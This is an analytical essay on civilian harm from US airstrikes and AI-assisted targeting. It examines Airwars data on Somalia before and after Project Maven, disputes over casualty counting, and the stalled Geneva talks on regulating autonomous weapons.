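People make targeting mistakes often enough that a ban on all machine errors would hold software to a standard no army meets. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation, supported by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, of 884 operations by the United States and its coalitions between 2007 and May 2025. The investigation counted at least 3,336 civilians killed or wounded. Wes Bryant, who was responsible for civilian protection at the Pentagon, said failures to identify civilians contributed to many of the deaths in night and dawn strikes, when suspects and families are at home.

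Such counts do not give a human error rate, because some of the victims stood near a real target, and a commander may have expected their deaths and judged them proportionate. Nour Kelzi, a researcher quoted in the same report, said the figures alone cannot prove that the attacks were unlawful. Comparing people with recognition software would require the number of times people chose the wrong target, divided by the number of targets they considered, including those they spared.

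Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, puts the deaths from US actions in Somalia at 91 to 167 in its tally *US Forces in Somalia*, while the US military has confirmed five. The human targeting record therefore looks 18 to 33 times worse by Airwars' count. The Intercept reported in 2020 that the US command for Africa claimed to have caused only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, although its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019.

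Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof. AFRICOM accepts responsibility only if the evidence makes it more likely than not that its strikes caused the harm. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports the use of this standard for 10 to 12 deaths in November 2025. The gap also depends on how the command classifies the dead. The Intercept (2019) describes a case in which it cited "circumstantial factors" for treating the dead as terrorists without saying what those factors were. A state that counted software errors by the official method and human errors by an independent one could make the software look better than people regardless of how it performed.

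### Somalia before and after Project Maven

The closest thing to a field comparison involves software that helps analysts rather than software on drones. Project Maven is a US military programme whose models search video and other sensor data for people, vehicles and other objects. People then decide whether to attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars study published with The Intercept on 18 November, compared civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives the figures for the first, second and fourth rows of the table, and the third row is derived from them.

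| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. A programme meant to find more targets faster could well increase the number of strikes.

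The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this rise could be due to chance. If the real risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in four.

Policy also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". Before that, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The looser rules applied for about nine of the 24 months before Maven and all 24 months after it. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

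Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and the figures support that finding, but they don't show that Maven caused the increase. Maven could have slightly improved individual decisions while looser rules made the overall result worse, and the study could not detect this.

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited by Bot Mutiny, puts the early models' detection accuracy below 30 per cent, and at times below 10, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. It does not link those figures to Somalia, where the programme had collected the footage for its first models, so the models may have been more accurate there.

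In a 2019 strike in Syria, a correct detection may have contributed to a wrongful attack. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, a claim the US military rejected. If he is right, the error was in deciding who was in the vehicle, and a standard detector test would still have counted the detection as a success.

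The US military acknowledged one civilian death from strikes in Iraq and Syria in early 2024 for which Maven helped identify targets. Airwars names the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission doesn't show whether the software, the analysts or the choice of weapon was at fault.

### Limits on use and the Geneva mandate

Governments disagree about whether the existing rules are enough. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a copy of a report by the German outlet heise, says that the United States, Russia and Israel reject new binding rules. Supporters of this position argue that the law already forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a military target, and that a state which reviews its weapons properly will not use such weapons. The United States has also long argued that better sensors and software could reduce civilian harm, and that a broad ban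 would prevent that reduction. But under the existing rules each state decides how much testing is enough, usually in secret, and if a drone keeps no record of its decisions, others have little evidence with which to challenge that judgement.

Besides the ban on targeting people and the limit to military objects described earlier, the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. In 2021 it also recommended using the remaining weapons only where there are no civilians, limiting the duration, area and scale of their use, and having people supervise them and be able to switch them off.

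These limits reduce the errors calculated above without any improvement to the software. Keeping drones to a stretch of front with no civilian traffic makes a false alarm less likely to be a civilian car. Limiting the search to known military positions raises the base rate. A shorter search gives the software fewer chances to be wrong, so the detector that made six false tank reports in a two-minute search would make one or two in 30 seconds. However, drones would miss targets outside the permitted place and time, and supervision is hardest where jamming is strongest.

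Most states favour new rules, and 163 backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026, according to Anews. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations at the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The proposal failed because the convention decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

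The conference gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The United States had wanted five years. The mandate avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference president said the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under existing humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. Germany and France support a similar approach, which would ban weapons entirely beyond human control and regulate other autonomous weapons.

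Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts start from elements they agreed by consensus in September 2026, whose legal status they left unsettled. HeadTopics reports that these elements lack central safeguards on traceability, predictability and reliability. The talks deal with systems that both select and attack a target, so the resulting rules would cover an onboard recogniser that chooses its own target but not Maven, which leaves the attack to people. A requirement to publish error rates or test a minimum number of cases would need the agreement of all 128 countries in the convention, including the three that oppose binding rules.
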